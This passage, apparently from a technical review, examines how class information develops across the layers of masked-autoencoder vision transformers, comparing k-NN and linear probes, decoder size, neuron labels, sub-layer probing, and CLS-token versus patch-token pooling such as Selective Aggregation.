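An encoder can score well on whole-image clustering by grouping images with similar backgrounds, so Walmer and colleagues also clustered single objects and parts of objects. They used human-drawn outlines from COCO, which contains everyday scenes with many objects, and PartImageNet, which marks parts of animals and vehicles. For each outline, they averaged the patch tokens that overlapped it, then ran k-means on the averages. This removes the background patches, but the object's tokens still contain background information that they picked up through attention.

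On whole objects, CLIP and the label-trained classifier had by far the highest purity, followed by DINO and MoCo v3, with MAE and BEiT much lower. On parts, MAE and BEiT were still last, but much closer to the others. So the MAE seems to be weak mainly at grouping whole objects by kind. This fits Shin and colleagues' finding that an MAE's patch vectors group by texture and colour, which may be enough to match one part to a similar one.

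Object and part purity generally peaked around layers 9 to 11, and earlier in BEiT. Even random noise reaches a fairly high purity on COCO because a few kinds of object make up much of the dataset, so those scores need careful interpretation.

### Larger encoders peak before the end

*MIM-Refiner* (Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach a different conclusion, finding that k-NN accuracy in MAE encoders peaks in the middle layers and then falls.

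Model size explains most of the difference. Walmer and colleagues' main results are for ViT-Base, where the MAE is best at the last of its 12 layers. In their appendix, the ViT-Large MAE is best at layer 20 of 24 (60.80%) and the ViT-Huge MAE at layer 23 of 32 (63.16%). The layer-by-layer curves in Alkin and colleagues' appendix show the same trend, with a steeper late decline in larger models. The trend also appears in other masked models, including data2vec 2.0, which predicts learned features instead of pixels.

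Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, published exact k-NN accuracies for several layers of the two larger MAEs that He and colleagues had released:

| Share of depth | ViT-Large (layer) | ViT-Huge (layer) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28.4% (12) | 51.1% (16) |
| 62.5% | 40.7% (15) | 61.9% (20) |
| 75% | 60.0% (18) | 62.1% (24) |
| 87.5% | 61.1% (21) | 60.1% (28) |
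| 100% | 57.7% (24) | 55.0% (32) |

Much of the class structure in ViT-Large forms between layers 15 and 18, where k-NN accuracy rises by 19 points. ViT-Huge peaks slightly higher than ViT-Large, but then loses 7 points and is lower at the output. Anyone who measured only the last layer would conclude that the larger encoder is worse at grouping images by class.

Alkin and colleagues found the same order at the last layer, with 51.1% for ViT-Base, 60.6% for ViT-Large and 58.1% for ViT-Huge. An MAE with two billion parameters reached 67.1%, so a larger encoder doesn't always score lower at the last layer. That model is wider but has only 24 layers, which suggests that depth may matter more than the number of parameters, although one model isn't enough to establish that.

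k-nearest-neighbour accuracy varies with the evaluation setup. The same ViT-Base MAE scored 45.2% in Walmer and colleagues' study and 51.1% in Alkin and colleagues', which weighted neighbours by similarity and tuned k for the masked models. The layer at which accuracy peaks is more comparable between studies than the peak accuracy itself.

### Gains in class structure and gains in reconstruction

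If the last layers of a large MAE don't improve class structure, they presumably do something else that lowers the training loss. To find out, Alkin and colleagues froze the encoder, attached a small two-layer decoder after every layer, and trained the decoders for 20 epochs. They then recorded each decoder's loss when reconstructing the hidden patches from its layer's output.

They then computed each layer's gain in k-NN accuracy and improvement in reconstruction loss over the layer before it. Dividing each series by its largest value puts both on the same scale. For example, in Yang and colleagues' figures for ViT-Huge, k-NN accuracy changes by +10.8, +0.2, −2.0 and −5.1 points over the four-layer steps from layer 16 to layer 32. Divided by the largest gain, these become 1.00, 0.02, −0.19 and −0.47.

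Alkin and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- **Early layers:** k-NN accuracy and reconstruction improve together.
- **Middle layers:** k-NN accuracy rises sharply, while reconstruction improves only slightly.
- **Late layers:** reconstruction improves faster again, while k-NN accuracy falls.

The two gains move together at the start of the encoder and in opposite directions at the end. A single correlation coefficient over all layers would hide this change.

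The result shows that class structure doesn't grow in step with how easily a decoder can recover the pixels. The middle layers do most to group images by class, but they do little for a decoder that reads their output directly. They probably still help reconstruction by computing something that later layers build on, since the reconstruction loss alone shaped their weights. A two-layer decoder can't reveal this indirect benefit, but an intervention on a middle layer of the complete model could.

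### Why late layers may do the decoder's work

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to reduce a single error, and the loss has no term for the boundary between them. If the decoder is too small to turn abstract features into pixels, the last encoder layers can still reduce the error by starting the conversion.

Such a shortage becomes more likely as the encoder grows. A transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights, so the default MAE decoder, with 8 layers of width 512, has about 25 million. The encoder has 85 million in ViT-Base, 302 million in ViT-Large and 629 million in ViT-Huge, so the decoder's share of all the weights falls from 23% to 8% to 4%. Alkin and colleagues argue that the small decoder of a large model eventually can't reduce the loss any further, and part of its task moves into the encoder.

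Walmer and colleagues also support this with a different measurement, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. In the ViT-Large and ViT-Huge MAEs, late layers were more similar to early layers than to middle ones, as expected if the late layers restore local detail. The ViT-Base MAE didn't show this pattern, but BEiT did at both sizes tested, Base and Large. BEiT has no separate decoder, so its own last layers must produce the prediction, which probably explains why its k-NN accuracy peaks at layer 8 of 12. BEiT also differs from MAE in predicting discrete codes and hiding only about 40% of each image, so the comparison isn't controlled.

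Yang and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the decoder. They trained ViT-Huge MAEs on ImageNet-21K, a larger image collection, and measured k-NN accuracy with decoders of different depths:

| Decoder layers | Width 512 | Width 768 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35.3% | 44.2% |
| 16 | 55.1% | 58.3% |
| 32 | 55.8% | 49.0% |
| 48 | 57.6% | 32.0% |

At the default width of 512, doubling the decoder's depth from 8 to 16 layers raises accuracy by almost 20 points, but at width 768, accuracy falls sharply beyond 16 layers. Yang and colleagues suggest that a very powerful decoder takes over the encoder's role in learning the representation. More decoder capacity can therefore improve or worsen how well the encoder's output groups images by class. But these scores don't show how accuracy changes from layer to layer, so a deeper decoder may have improved the whole encoder instead of removing a late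 decline.

Pixio, a much larger model, has 48 encoder layers and a 32-layer decoder. Its k-NN accuracy falls from 70.8% at layer 30 to 68.4% at layer 48, a loss of 2.4 points, compared with 7.1 in the original ViT-Huge. The deeper decoder may be one reason for the smaller drop, but Pixio also hides larger blocks of patches, has eight CLS tokens instead of one, and was trained on two billion web images.

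Several findings suggest that a small decoder isn't the whole explanation:

- Hiding blocks of 2×2 patches instead of single patches raised k-NN accuracy by 19 points in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, with the default decoder unchanged.
- They also gave the decoder features from four depths of the encoder, so that the last layer wouldn't have to carry all the fine detail. The improvements were marginal and inconsistent.
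- CrossMAE, a variant of MAE that can use a deeper decoder, still loses k-NN accuracy in its late layers, according to Alkin and colleagues.
- *PhiJEPA* (2026) describes an encoder that learns by predicting features, not pixels. Its ViT-Large version is also strongest a few layers before the end, and k-NN accuracy is highest at layer 22 of 24.

The last case suggests that a late decline can occur even when the model doesn't reconstruct pixels. A broader version of the argument could still apply, since the final layers of any masked model may specialise in whatever the model predicts.

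### Why k-NN and linear probes disagree

Alkin and colleagues report that the last layer of the ViT-Large MAE reaches 60.6% accuracy with k-NN and 77.5% with a linear probe.

Part of this gap arises because the probes had different inputs. The k-NN probe used only the CLS token of the last layer. The linear probe could also use the average patch token and the combined outputs of the last four layers, and Alkin and colleagues kept whichever version scored best. Giving the k-NN probe the CLS tokens of the last four layers raised its accuracy to 63.3%. He and colleagues obtained 75.8% with a linear probe limited to the encoder's final output. Unequal inputs therefore account for only a few points of the gap, and about 15 points remain.

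The rest probably comes from the scale of the features, as in the earlier example where one coordinate had a very large range and the other determined the class. Dimensions with a large spread can determine which images count as neighbours, while a linear probe can give them small weights.

In *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024), Vanyan, Barseghyan and colleagues found such dimensions in an MAE. They classified patches of street photographs as road, car, sky and so on, using 72 labelled images. Their score was mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. With the single nearest neighbour, the MAE scored only 0.058. Deleting the 10 highest-variance dimensions out of 768 raised the score to 0.170, and deleting 200 raised it to 0.295.

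These deletions did not hurt the linear probe, although the 200 dimensions contained nearly all the variance of the patch vectors. The dimensions therefore did little to tell the patches apart, yet they dominated the distances between them. They also made the k-NN probe fragile. With even the mildest image corruption that Vanyan and colleagues tried, it assigned every patch to the same class, usually vegetation or sky. In DINO and in a ViT trained on labels, the variance was spread much more evenly, and k-NN and linear probes performed about equally well.

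Results for whole images also support this. Batch normalisation rescales each feature to the same spread before the classifier. In the study by Walmer and colleagues, it raised linear probe accuracy on the MAE's CLS token from 49.5% to 59.3%, but on MoCo v3's only from 74.3% to 74.5%. The rescaling adds no new information, since a linear probe could in principle learn it through its own weights. The MAE's gain of roughly 10 points therefore suggests that its features have such uneven scales that the probe has trouble finding good weights in a limited number of training steps.

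The low k-NN scores therefore underestimate how much class information the MAE has, but they reflect fairly well how its images are arranged. Alkin and colleagues also ran k-means on the last layer of the ViT-Large MAE, using all 1,000 classes. The clusters matched the classes for only 18.5% of images. The silhouette score was −0.059 on a scale from −1 to 1. By this measure, an image is on average slightly closer to some other class than to its own. A linear probe can largely separate the classes, but they don't form the compact groups that the t-SNE maps of ten classes might suggest.

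Uneven scales could also contribute to the late decline in k-NN accuracy. If the high-variance dimensions grow in the last layers, neighbours will become less informative even if a linear probe can still separate the classes. Uneven scales can't explain everything, because trained probes also get worse. Yang and colleagues fitted a linear classifier that labels the regions of an image, and its mIoU fell from 38.4% at layer 20 of ViT-Huge to 35.1% at layer 32. Linear estimates of distance to the camera became less accurate over the same layers. Several kinds of information besides class thus seem to become harder to read in the late layers.

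### Labels for single neurons

The scores so far use all dimensions of a layer at once. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) examined one neuron at a time in four ViT-Base models: an MAE, CLIP, DINOv2 (a successor to DINO) and a ViT trained on labels. In each of the 12 layers, they tried to describe each of the feedforward step's 768 outputs in a single word.

Dorszewski and colleagues used a method called CLIP-Dissect. It passes about 113,000 images through the model and records which ones activate each neuron most strongly. CLIP then scores how well each image matches each of 20,000 common English words. The method labels each neuron with the word that best fits its strongest images, relative to how common that word is across all the images. A neuron that responds most strongly to lawns and leaves might get the label "green". The researchers kept only labels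 with an above-average score for their layer, which left about 330 neurons per layer in the MAE. They then sorted the words into categories such as colours, textures and objects.

Colours were the main category in the first layer of all four models and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The number of different labels per layer started below 100 and roughly doubled with depth. The MAE followed this pattern but had the fewest different labels, and almost half of its labelled neurons in the middle layers had texture or material labels, a larger share than in the other models.

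This agrees well with the k-NN results for ViT-Base. The MAE's neurons move towards objects later and less completely than those of the other models, and they don't return to colours at the end, just as the MAE's k-NN accuracy doesn't fall.

However, the labels are only a rough guide. Each describes only the images that activate a neuron most strongly, and CLIP, which learned from captions, matches those images to words. In a user study by CLIP-Dissect's developers, between 55% and 80% of the descriptions fitted, and 20% to 30% of neurons had no simple description. Nor does a neuron labelled "dog" show that the layer can distinguish a beagle from a terrier, which ImageNet accuracy requires.

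Applying the same method to larger MAEs would test the decoder explanation. If the last layers of ViT-Large and ViT-Huge prepare pixels for reconstruction, labels for colours and textures should become more common again in those layers.

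## Trained classifiers on intermediate layers

A trained classifier can give small weights to the high-variance dimensions that distort an MAE's nearest-neighbour scores, so it is a better test of whether a layer separates the classes at all. However, its score also depends on how well it was trained.

Alain and Bengio, who introduced linear probes, point out that fitting one to fixed features is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. In principle, each layer has one lowest achievable loss, and differences in that loss between layers come from their features.

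In practice, training often ends before the probe reaches that optimum. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing*, trained a linear probe on the final CLS token of a ViT-Base MAE for five epochs and obtained 56.65% on ImageNet. Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Objectives Matter*, trained theirs for 100 or 200 epochs, searched 216 combinations of settings, and obtained 67.73%. Most of this 11-point difference probably comes from how the probes were trained. If a short schedule lowers accuracy more at one layer than at the next, the accuracy curve will show a rise or fall that doesn't reflect a change in the features.

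Alain and Bengio also found that untrained layers can help a probe. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before training, when their weights were random. A rise in probe accuracy over the first few layers of an MAE is therefore weak evidence about pretraining unless the same probe does worse on an untrained copy. They were also concerned that a probe could memorise its training labels if a layer had millions of features. This matters less for a ViT-Base, whose CLS token and mean patch embedding each have 768 numbers at every layer.

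### SimMIM's last layers work as a decoder

Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, fitted linear probes to the intermediate layers of two ViT-Base encoders, one trained with MoCo v3 and the other with SimMIM, which, unlike an MAE, has no deep decoder. Probe accuracy was higher for SimMIM in the early layers and for MoCo v3 in the later ones. MoCo v3's accuracy rose with depth, while SimMIM's fell at the end of the network. SimMIM's best layer scored below MoCo v3's best.

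Park and colleagues attribute the fall to how SimMIM produces its output. Its encoder processes the mask tokens together with the visible patches, and a shallow head then predicts the pixels, so the encoder's last layers have to do most of the conversion from features to pixels. In an MAE, the separate decoder can do this conversion. Park and colleagues expected this to help linear probing, since the encoder's last layers are free to keep features that separate the classes.

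They compared how patch tokens vary across the image in SimMIM and the MAE, but did not probe the MAE layer by layer. A Fourier transform splits this variation into low frequencies, which change slowly across the image, and high frequencies, which change sharply between neighbouring patches. SimMIM's last four layers weaken the high frequencies. Among the MAE's late encoder layers, only the last one does, and the MAE's decoder favours low frequencies. So SimMIM's encoder seems to do smoothing that an MAE does mostly in its decoder.

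This evidence is indirect, because smoother tokens aren't necessarily worse at separating classes. MAE's large lead over SimMIM under a final-layer linear probe supports the same conclusion, but the two methods also hide patches differently. A separate decoder doesn't always prevent a middle-layer peak, since large MAEs still have one.

### Accuracy across the layers of an MAE

Later results from linear probes on MAE itself fit the expectation. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) mainly studied language models, where some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every text task they tried. They also probed five vision models on ImageNet-1K: MAE, BEiT, DINOv2, a ViT trained on labels, and AIM, which predicts image patches one after another. Accuracy increased towards the final layers in every model except AIM, where it peaked in the middle.

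Skean and colleagues concluded that autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each element from the ones before it, causes the middle peak. That may be right for AIM, but it can't be the only cause. SimMIM and BEiT aren't autoregressive, yet SimMIM's accuracy also falls at the end, and BEiT's k-NN accuracy also peaks well before the last layer.

Wang and Zhang probed layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 of an MAE and three other encoders on photographs of 200 bird species. They compared linear probes on the CLS token and on the mean patch embedding with a patch-ordering probe, which learns which patches to read and in what order. The patch-ordering probe's accuracy generally increased with depth in all four encoders and reached 58.79% on the MAE, compared with 36.46% for the CLS probe. The gap was already large at layer 3 of DINOv2, where the patch-ordering probe scored 33.62% and the CLS probe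 6.87%. The depth at which class information seems to appear therefore depends on which tokens the probe reads. Four layers are too few to locate a peak precisely.

Shekhar and colleagues measured k-NN accuracy (k = 20) after every layer of ViT-Base encoders trained with MAE, MoCo v3 and DINO, once with the CLS token and once with the mean patch embedding. The MAE and MoCo v3 accuracy curves separate after layer 3. This matches a comparison by centred kernel alignment, in which the first quarter of the MAE encoder's layers resembles the first half of MoCo v3's.

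Shekhar and colleagues describe the separation of the curves both as the MAE diverging from MoCo v3 and as the MAE's class separability starting to decrease. The first description is more plausible, because Walmer and colleagues also used 20 neighbours and the CLS token, and their ViT-Base MAE did best at layer 12. The MAE most likely continues to improve after layer 3, but more slowly than MoCo v3.

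With the mean patch embedding, MAE is closer to the joint-embedding models in the last layers. Shekhar and colleagues infer that DINO and MoCo v3, unlike MAE, collect class information in the CLS token in their final layers. In MoCo v3's last layer, k-NN on the CLS token does almost as well as a trained probe.

### Adding earlier layers to the last one

If an MAE doesn't gather its class information in the final CLS token, some of it may be easier to read from earlier layers. Shekhar and colleagues tested this by joining CLS tokens from several layers into one long vector and fitting a linear probe to it. They first rescaled the features, so that layers with longer vectors would not dominate. The ImageNet accuracies, in per cent, are averages over the five best runs of each search:

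| ViT-Base encoder | Last layer | Last + best intermediate layer | All 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 77.78 | 77.97 | 77.24 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.33 | 76.61 | 75.77 |
| MAE | 67.73 | 69.53 | 70.12 |

Giving the probe one additional layer raises the MAE's accuracy by 1.8 points, and giving it all the layers raises accuracy by 2.4. DINO and MoCo v3 gain at most 0.3 points from one additional layer and lose about half a point when the probe uses all of them.

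A longer vector gives the probe more weights, which might help regardless of what the vector contains. To check this, Shekhar and colleagues joined the last layer's CLS token to a copy of itself, and the gain disappeared. That control is rather weak, because a linear probe can't compute anything from two copies that it couldn't compute from one. DINO and MoCo v3 are a better control, because their probes received just as many additional numbers from different layers and hardly improved.

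The losses in accuracy with all 12 layers must come from fitting the probe, because a probe that gave the additional layers zero weight would do exactly as well as before. With 9,216 inputs and 1,000 classes, the probe has 9.2 million weights to learn from 1.3 million images. The same difficulty may affect the MAE, so its other layers could add more than the measured 2.4 points.

Shekhar and colleagues conclude that class information in an MAE is distributed across layers, but adding an earlier layer to a probe can improve its accuracy even if that layer contains no class information. Suppose that after layer 8 one coordinate of the CLS token holds a number n, spread evenly between −10 and 10 and unrelated to the class. Layers 9 to 12 then add +1 to it for cats and −1 for dogs. A threshold at zero on the final value, n + 1 or n − 1, classifies only 55% of images correctly, because n usually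 determines the sign. A probe on layer 8 alone does no better than guessing. A linear probe that reads both layers can subtract n from the final value and classify every image correctly.

In this example, the final layer contains the class information, and layer 8 only helps remove what hides it. Conversely, an early layer can produce a clear class signal that later layers obscure. Joining the layers gives the same gain in both cases. Probing each layer alone helps tell them apart, because the earlier layer would score well on its own only in the second case.

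In a joint-embedding model, intermediate layers can also classify images that the last layer gets wrong. Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Vertical Fusion*, trained a separate non-linear probe on the CLS token of each layer of a ViT-Base DINOv2, using 16 datasets. On ImageNet, the last-layer probe misclassified 10,971 of 50,000 images. Of these, 1,964 (18%) were classified correctly by at least one earlier probe, and layer 11 alone classified 1,356 correctly.

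On the other datasets this share ranged from 20% to 76%, but the high values need some caution because chance can inflate them when there are few classes. With only two classes, any earlier probe that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right, so eleven coin flips would "recover" over 99.9% of the errors. Chance has almost no effect with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Di Salvo and colleagues also trained a small network to combine the layers. Averaged over the datasets, it closed 45% of the gap between the best single layer and a perfect choice among all the layers' answers. So joint-embedding models can benefit from earlier layers too. The near-zero gains for DINO and MoCo v3 apply to linear probes on ImageNet, where their last layer is already strong.

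### Non-linear probes on the last layer

Class information can also be present in the last layer in a form that a linear probe can't read, as when four clouds of points sit at the corners of a square and diagonally opposite clouds share a class. Shekhar and colleagues tested for this with deeper probes on the final CLS token. Each additional probe layer consisted of a linear map, a normalisation step and a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

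A three-layer probe raised the MAE's accuracy by 1.33 points, to about 69%. The joint-embedding models DINO and MoCo v3 gained 0.44 and 0.48 points from a two-layer probe and nothing from deeper ones. The MAE therefore stores some of its class information non-linearly, and slightly more of it than the other two models do.

Both gains are small compared with the 8.6-point gap between the MAE and MoCo v3 under a linear probe. Reading all 12 layers closes just over a quarter of that gap, and the deeper probe closes about 15%. The two gains may overlap, and this comparison did not test the methods together. In the 2025 study of attentive probes, learning how much weight to give each patch token added almost 8 points, so relying on the single CLS token seems to be a bigger limitation than the choice of layer or the linearity of the probe.

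Shekhar and colleagues also compared what the final CLS tokens contain. They trained an image generator that received only the CLS vector of a photograph, then generated several images from each vector. Details that stayed the same across these images were probably in the vector, and details that varied were not. The generated objects faced either way with DINO or MoCo v3, but with the MAE they always faced the same way as in the original photograph.

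This difference is consistent with how the models are trained. MoCo v3 and DINO learn to match randomly flipped views of a photograph, which encourages them to ignore left and right. An MAE has to put pixels in the correct place, so it has to represent which way an animal faces. A classifier has to give both orientations the same label, so this plausibly explains part of the MAE's lower linear accuracy, although a few generated examples aren't enough to measure how much.

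The MAE's features do better on tasks that depend on location. With a frozen encoder, the MAE reached an average precision of 30.25 on COCO object detection, compared with 28.75 for MoCo v3. Average precision measures how well a detector finds objects and places their boxes. Adding features from earlier layers improved detection for both kinds of encoder, so MoCo v3's last layer holds nearly all the class information that a linear probe can use, but not all the useful information about where objects are.

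### Probing inside a layer

All these probes take as input the running sum at the end of a layer. A layer also computes several intermediate results, and two studies led by Ambroise Odonnat tested whether those are better inputs. In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (March 2026), Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues studied a ViT-Base trained on labels to classify ImageNet-21K images. They fitted linear classifiers to the CLS token at eight points in every layer, on 11 datasets.

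The feedforward step contains three of these points. Its first linear map expands each token from 768 to 3,072 numbers, an activation function sets most negative values close to zero, and a second linear map reduces the token to 768 numbers again. The table gives the best accuracy over all 12 layers, in per cent, for three of the datasets:

| Point in the layer | Numbers per token | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with speckle noise | Sketch |
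|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before attention | 768 | 91.94 | 59.75 | 32.36 |
| Attention output | 768 | 91.98 | 61.85 | 30.95 |
| Running sum after attention | 768 | 92.19 | 60.25 | 33.32 |
| Normalisation before feedforward | 768 | 92.20 | 59.95 | 33.07 |
| First linear map | 3,072 | 92.28 | 59.90 | 31.11 |
| Activation | 3,072 | 85.30 | 63.35 | 34.90 |
| Second linear map | 768 | 89.98 | 58.00 | 28.45 |
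| Running sum after feedforward | 768 | 92.07 | 59.80 | 32.99 |

The activation was the best point to probe on seven of the 11 datasets, which were the five with artificially corrupted photographs and the two with clip art or sketches. It was the worst on CIFAR-10, flowers and pets, which are closer to the pretraining images. Each corrupted dataset has only 2,000 test images, so differences of half a point between rows mean little, but the activation's 3.6-point lead over the usual running sum is less likely to be noise.

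The activation has four times as many numbers as the running sum, but this alone doesn't explain its lead. The first linear map has just as many and scores no better than the normalised token it starts from. That is expected, because a linear probe on W₁x + b₁ can't compute anything that a linear probe on x couldn't. After the activation, the probe computes

W · GELU(W₁x + b₁) + b

where x is the normalised token, W₁ and b₁ are the model's own frozen weights, GELU is the activation function, and only W and b are trained. This is a two-layer non-linear probe whose first layer comes from pretraining. A higher score at the activation may therefore have the same cause as the MAE's gain from a deeper probe, namely class information that a linear probe on the running sum can't reach.

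*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, November 2026) extended the comparison to more than 144,000 probes on vision and language models. Nearly 90,000 of them covered 15 vision models and 18 image datasets, and took the mean patch embedding as input instead of the CLS token. The activation was the best place to probe in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, compared with only 5.9% for the usual choice, the running sum after the feedforward step.

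Choosing both the point and the layer gained more than choosing either alone. Odonnat and colleagues defined the maximum possible gain as the improvement of the best point in any layer over the final running sum. On average, reading the running sum at the best layer achieved 31.9% of this gain, reading the activation of the last layer achieved 41.9%, and reading the activation of the best layer achieved 78.1%.

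These maximum gains are somewhat optimistic, as Odonnat and colleagues acknowledge, because they selected the best location by its test accuracy. A 24-layer model has 192 locations, so the highest score will be partly luck. The activation of the last layer is a single fixed location, although they chose it after seeing the results. It beat the running sum in 63.7% of the combinations, so it isn't a safe choice for every model and dataset.

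The two studies got different results for the last layers. In the March study, the activation did well in the middle layers of the supervised ViT, but its accuracy dropped sharply in the last layers under strong distribution shift. In the November study, the last layer most often performed best. The change from the CLS token to averaged patches may explain this, but the November study also used different models and datasets.

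### Harder datasets favour earlier layers

In the March study, Odonnat and colleagues also questioned whether autoregressive training explains where the best layer falls. They point out that Skean and colleagues ran their vision experiments only on ImageNet, which the models had already seen in pretraining. On datasets less like the pretraining images, the late layers of the supervised ViT lost accuracy, and the drop was larger when the datasets appeared to differ more. After the model was fine-tuned on the same dataset, accuracy again increased up to the last layer. A model without autoregressive training can therefore have its best layer in the middle or at the end, depending on the test images.

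Odonnat and colleagues found the same tendency across their 15 vision models. They defined a dataset's difficulty as the average error of a probe on the final running sum. The maximum gain from probing a better location increased with this difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean the two orderings match exactly).

Part of this correlation follows from the room for improvement, since a model with 99% accuracy can't gain more than one point. As a share of the remaining errors, the gain isn't necessarily larger on a more difficult dataset, at least for the supervised ViT with 307 million parameters. In that model, using the best location removed about half of the errors on flowers (from 89.9% to 95.3% accuracy) but only 3% of those on RxRx1, a set of microscope images (from 2.1% to 4.8%).

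A test with corrupted images is more informative about depth. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on versions with increasing amounts of noise, blur and other damage. As the damage increased, the best probes were on earlier layers. More room for improvement could explain larger gains, but not a change in which layer is best.

None of this work tested an MAE. The vision models in the November study were supervised ViTs, DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2, an autoregressive successor to AIM, so extending the results to MAE is an inference. An MAE might gain as much or more. The average gain was largest for the supervised ViTs, which had the least pretraining data, and the standard MAE also had little, only 1.3 million photographs. The MAE also gains from a three-layer probe, which suggests that the activation might make more class information readable.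 But an MAE's feedforward steps learn to support pixel prediction, and the non-linear features that help with this need not be the ones that separate classes.

Unfamiliar images can't explain the late decline in large MAEs, because it occurs even on ImageNet-1K, the dataset they were trained on. For those models, the pressure to prepare pixels for the decoder remains a better candidate. Unfamiliar images could cause a further decline, which might also affect ViT-Base. Probing a ViT-Base MAE on sketches or corrupted photographs, at all eight points in each layer, would test this directly.

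## The CLS token compared with the patch tokens

Using earlier layers or a non-linear probe recovered little of the accuracy that the MAE's CLS token lacks, so the patch tokens are the obvious place to look for the rest.

In *Beyond [cls]* (2024), Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues asked whether masked models have weak features or the usual probes use them badly. They measured which tokens the CLS token draws on, then replaced it with a weighted average of the patch tokens.

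### What the CLS token attends to

In each attention step, the CLS token divides a total weight of 1 between itself and the patches. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues measured these weights for every head on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged them within each layer. The MAE's CLS token gives about 40–50% of the weight to itself. In DINO, MoCo v3 and iBOT (which adds masked prediction to DINO's objective), that share falls with depth, so the CLS token takes in more from the patches.

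All tokens pass through the same weights, but the CLS token stays distinct from the patches. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that the normalisation before attention brings the cosine similarity between CLS and patch tokens close to zero, and that attention then raises it again. This separation may make it easier for a CLS token to attend to itself far more than to any single patch.

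To measure how evenly the CLS token spreads the remaining weight, Przewięźlikowski and colleagues rescaled the patch weights aᵢ to add up to 1 and computed their entropy:

H = −Σ aᵢ ln aᵢ

The entropy H of the weights is highest, at ln 196 ≈ 5.28, when all 196 patches have equal weight. If ten patches share the weight equally and the others have none, H is ln 10 ≈ 2.30, so exp(H) works as an effective number of patches. Averaged over the layers, the entropy is 5.03 for the MAE and 4.70 for DINO, or about 153 patches against 110. The difference is larger in the deeper layers, where the weights concentrate on fewer patches in DINO and MoCo v3 but hardly do so in the MAE.

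The CLS token's high attention to itself is probably not what makes it weak in the MAE. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues also fine-tuned the MAE on labels, with the classifier on the CLS token. The token's attention to itself rose further, but the entropy of its attention over the patches fell to the level of the joint-embedding models, and linear-probe accuracy rose from 67.8% to 80.0%. A good CLS token can therefore attend mostly to itself, as long as the remaining attention goes to useful patches. However, fine-tuning changes the whole encoder, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the entropy.

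The MAE's CLS token seems to be little more than an average of the patch embeddings, with a slight preference for informative patches. A linear probe on the token is right 67.8% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the mean patch embedding, which is roughly what the token would collect if it attended to all patches equally. Shin and colleagues describe the token as practically a random vector, on the grounds that training does not update it. This can't be literally true, given the probe's accuracy and the fact that the prediction error reaches the token through attention.

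The CLS token's slight lead over the average patch embedding depends on the evaluation. In Wang and Zhang's five-epoch test on ImageNet, the average patch embedding beat the CLS token by 58.1% to 56.7%. Learned patch weights reached 67.7%, so weighting the patches helps even with a short training schedule.

### Selective Aggregation

Przewięźlikowski and colleagues call their weighted average Selective Aggregation. It amounts to an attentive probe with one query. Each patch token zᵢ from the last layer gets a weight sᵢ proportional to exp(t(zᵢ)), where t(zᵢ) = u·zᵢ + c is a learned score, and the linear classifier takes as input

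z_select = Σ sᵢ zᵢ

Training uses labels to fit the classifier and the scoring function t together. The scoring function adds 769 weights to the classifier's roughly 769,000.

Suppose a photograph of a dog on a sofa has just three patches, each with a token of two numbers. The first number is high for patches that show an animal. The second is positive for evidence of a dog and negative for evidence of a cat, and sofas and carpets are more common in cat photographs:

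| Patch | Token | Equal weight | t(z) = first number | Selective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | (3, 1) | 0.33 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Sofa | (0, −0.8) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Carpet | (0, −0.5) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.045 |

The plain average of the tokens is (1, −0.1), and its negative second number indicates a cat. With the selective weights, the same tokens give a second number of about 0.91 − 0.06 = 0.85, which clearly indicates a dog.

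A linear classifier gives the same result whether it scores the mean patch embedding or scores each patch and then averages the scores. A linear probe on the mean patch embedding therefore weights every patch's score equally, and Selective Aggregation changes those weights.

These are the ImageNet accuracies, in per cent, for several of the encoders that Przewięźlikowski and colleagues tested:

| Encoder | Mean patch | CLS | Selective |
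|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-Small | 47.1 | 47.4 | 54.4 |
| MAE, ViT-Base | 65.8 | 67.8 | 71.6 |
| MAE, ViT-Large | 73.0 | 75.8 | 77.4 |
| MAE, ViT-Huge | 73.8 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| SimMIM, ViT-Base (layer 8) | 54.3 | 51.5 | 62.8 |
| I-JEPA, ViT-Huge | 77.7 | none | 79.2 |
| CAPI, ViT-Large | 76.2 | none | 82.4 |
| DINO, ViT-Base | 71.1 | 76.6 | 75.2 |
| MoCo v3, ViT-Base | 71.1 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| MAE, ViT-Base, fine-tuned | 76.6 | 80.0 | 79.1 |

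I-JEPA and CAPI have no CLS token, and they predict learned features of the hidden patches instead of pixels. Their gains suggest that pixel prediction alone doesn't explain why averaging patch tokens works badly for masked models.

Selective weights also beat equal weights for DINO and MoCo v3, by about 4 points. Unlike the MAE's CLS token, however, their CLS tokens already weight the patches selectively. DINO's CLS token is 1.4 points better than the selected patches. Adding the MAE's CLS token to the weighted average gives 71.5% instead of 71.6%, so the token seems to hold little class information that the patches lack.

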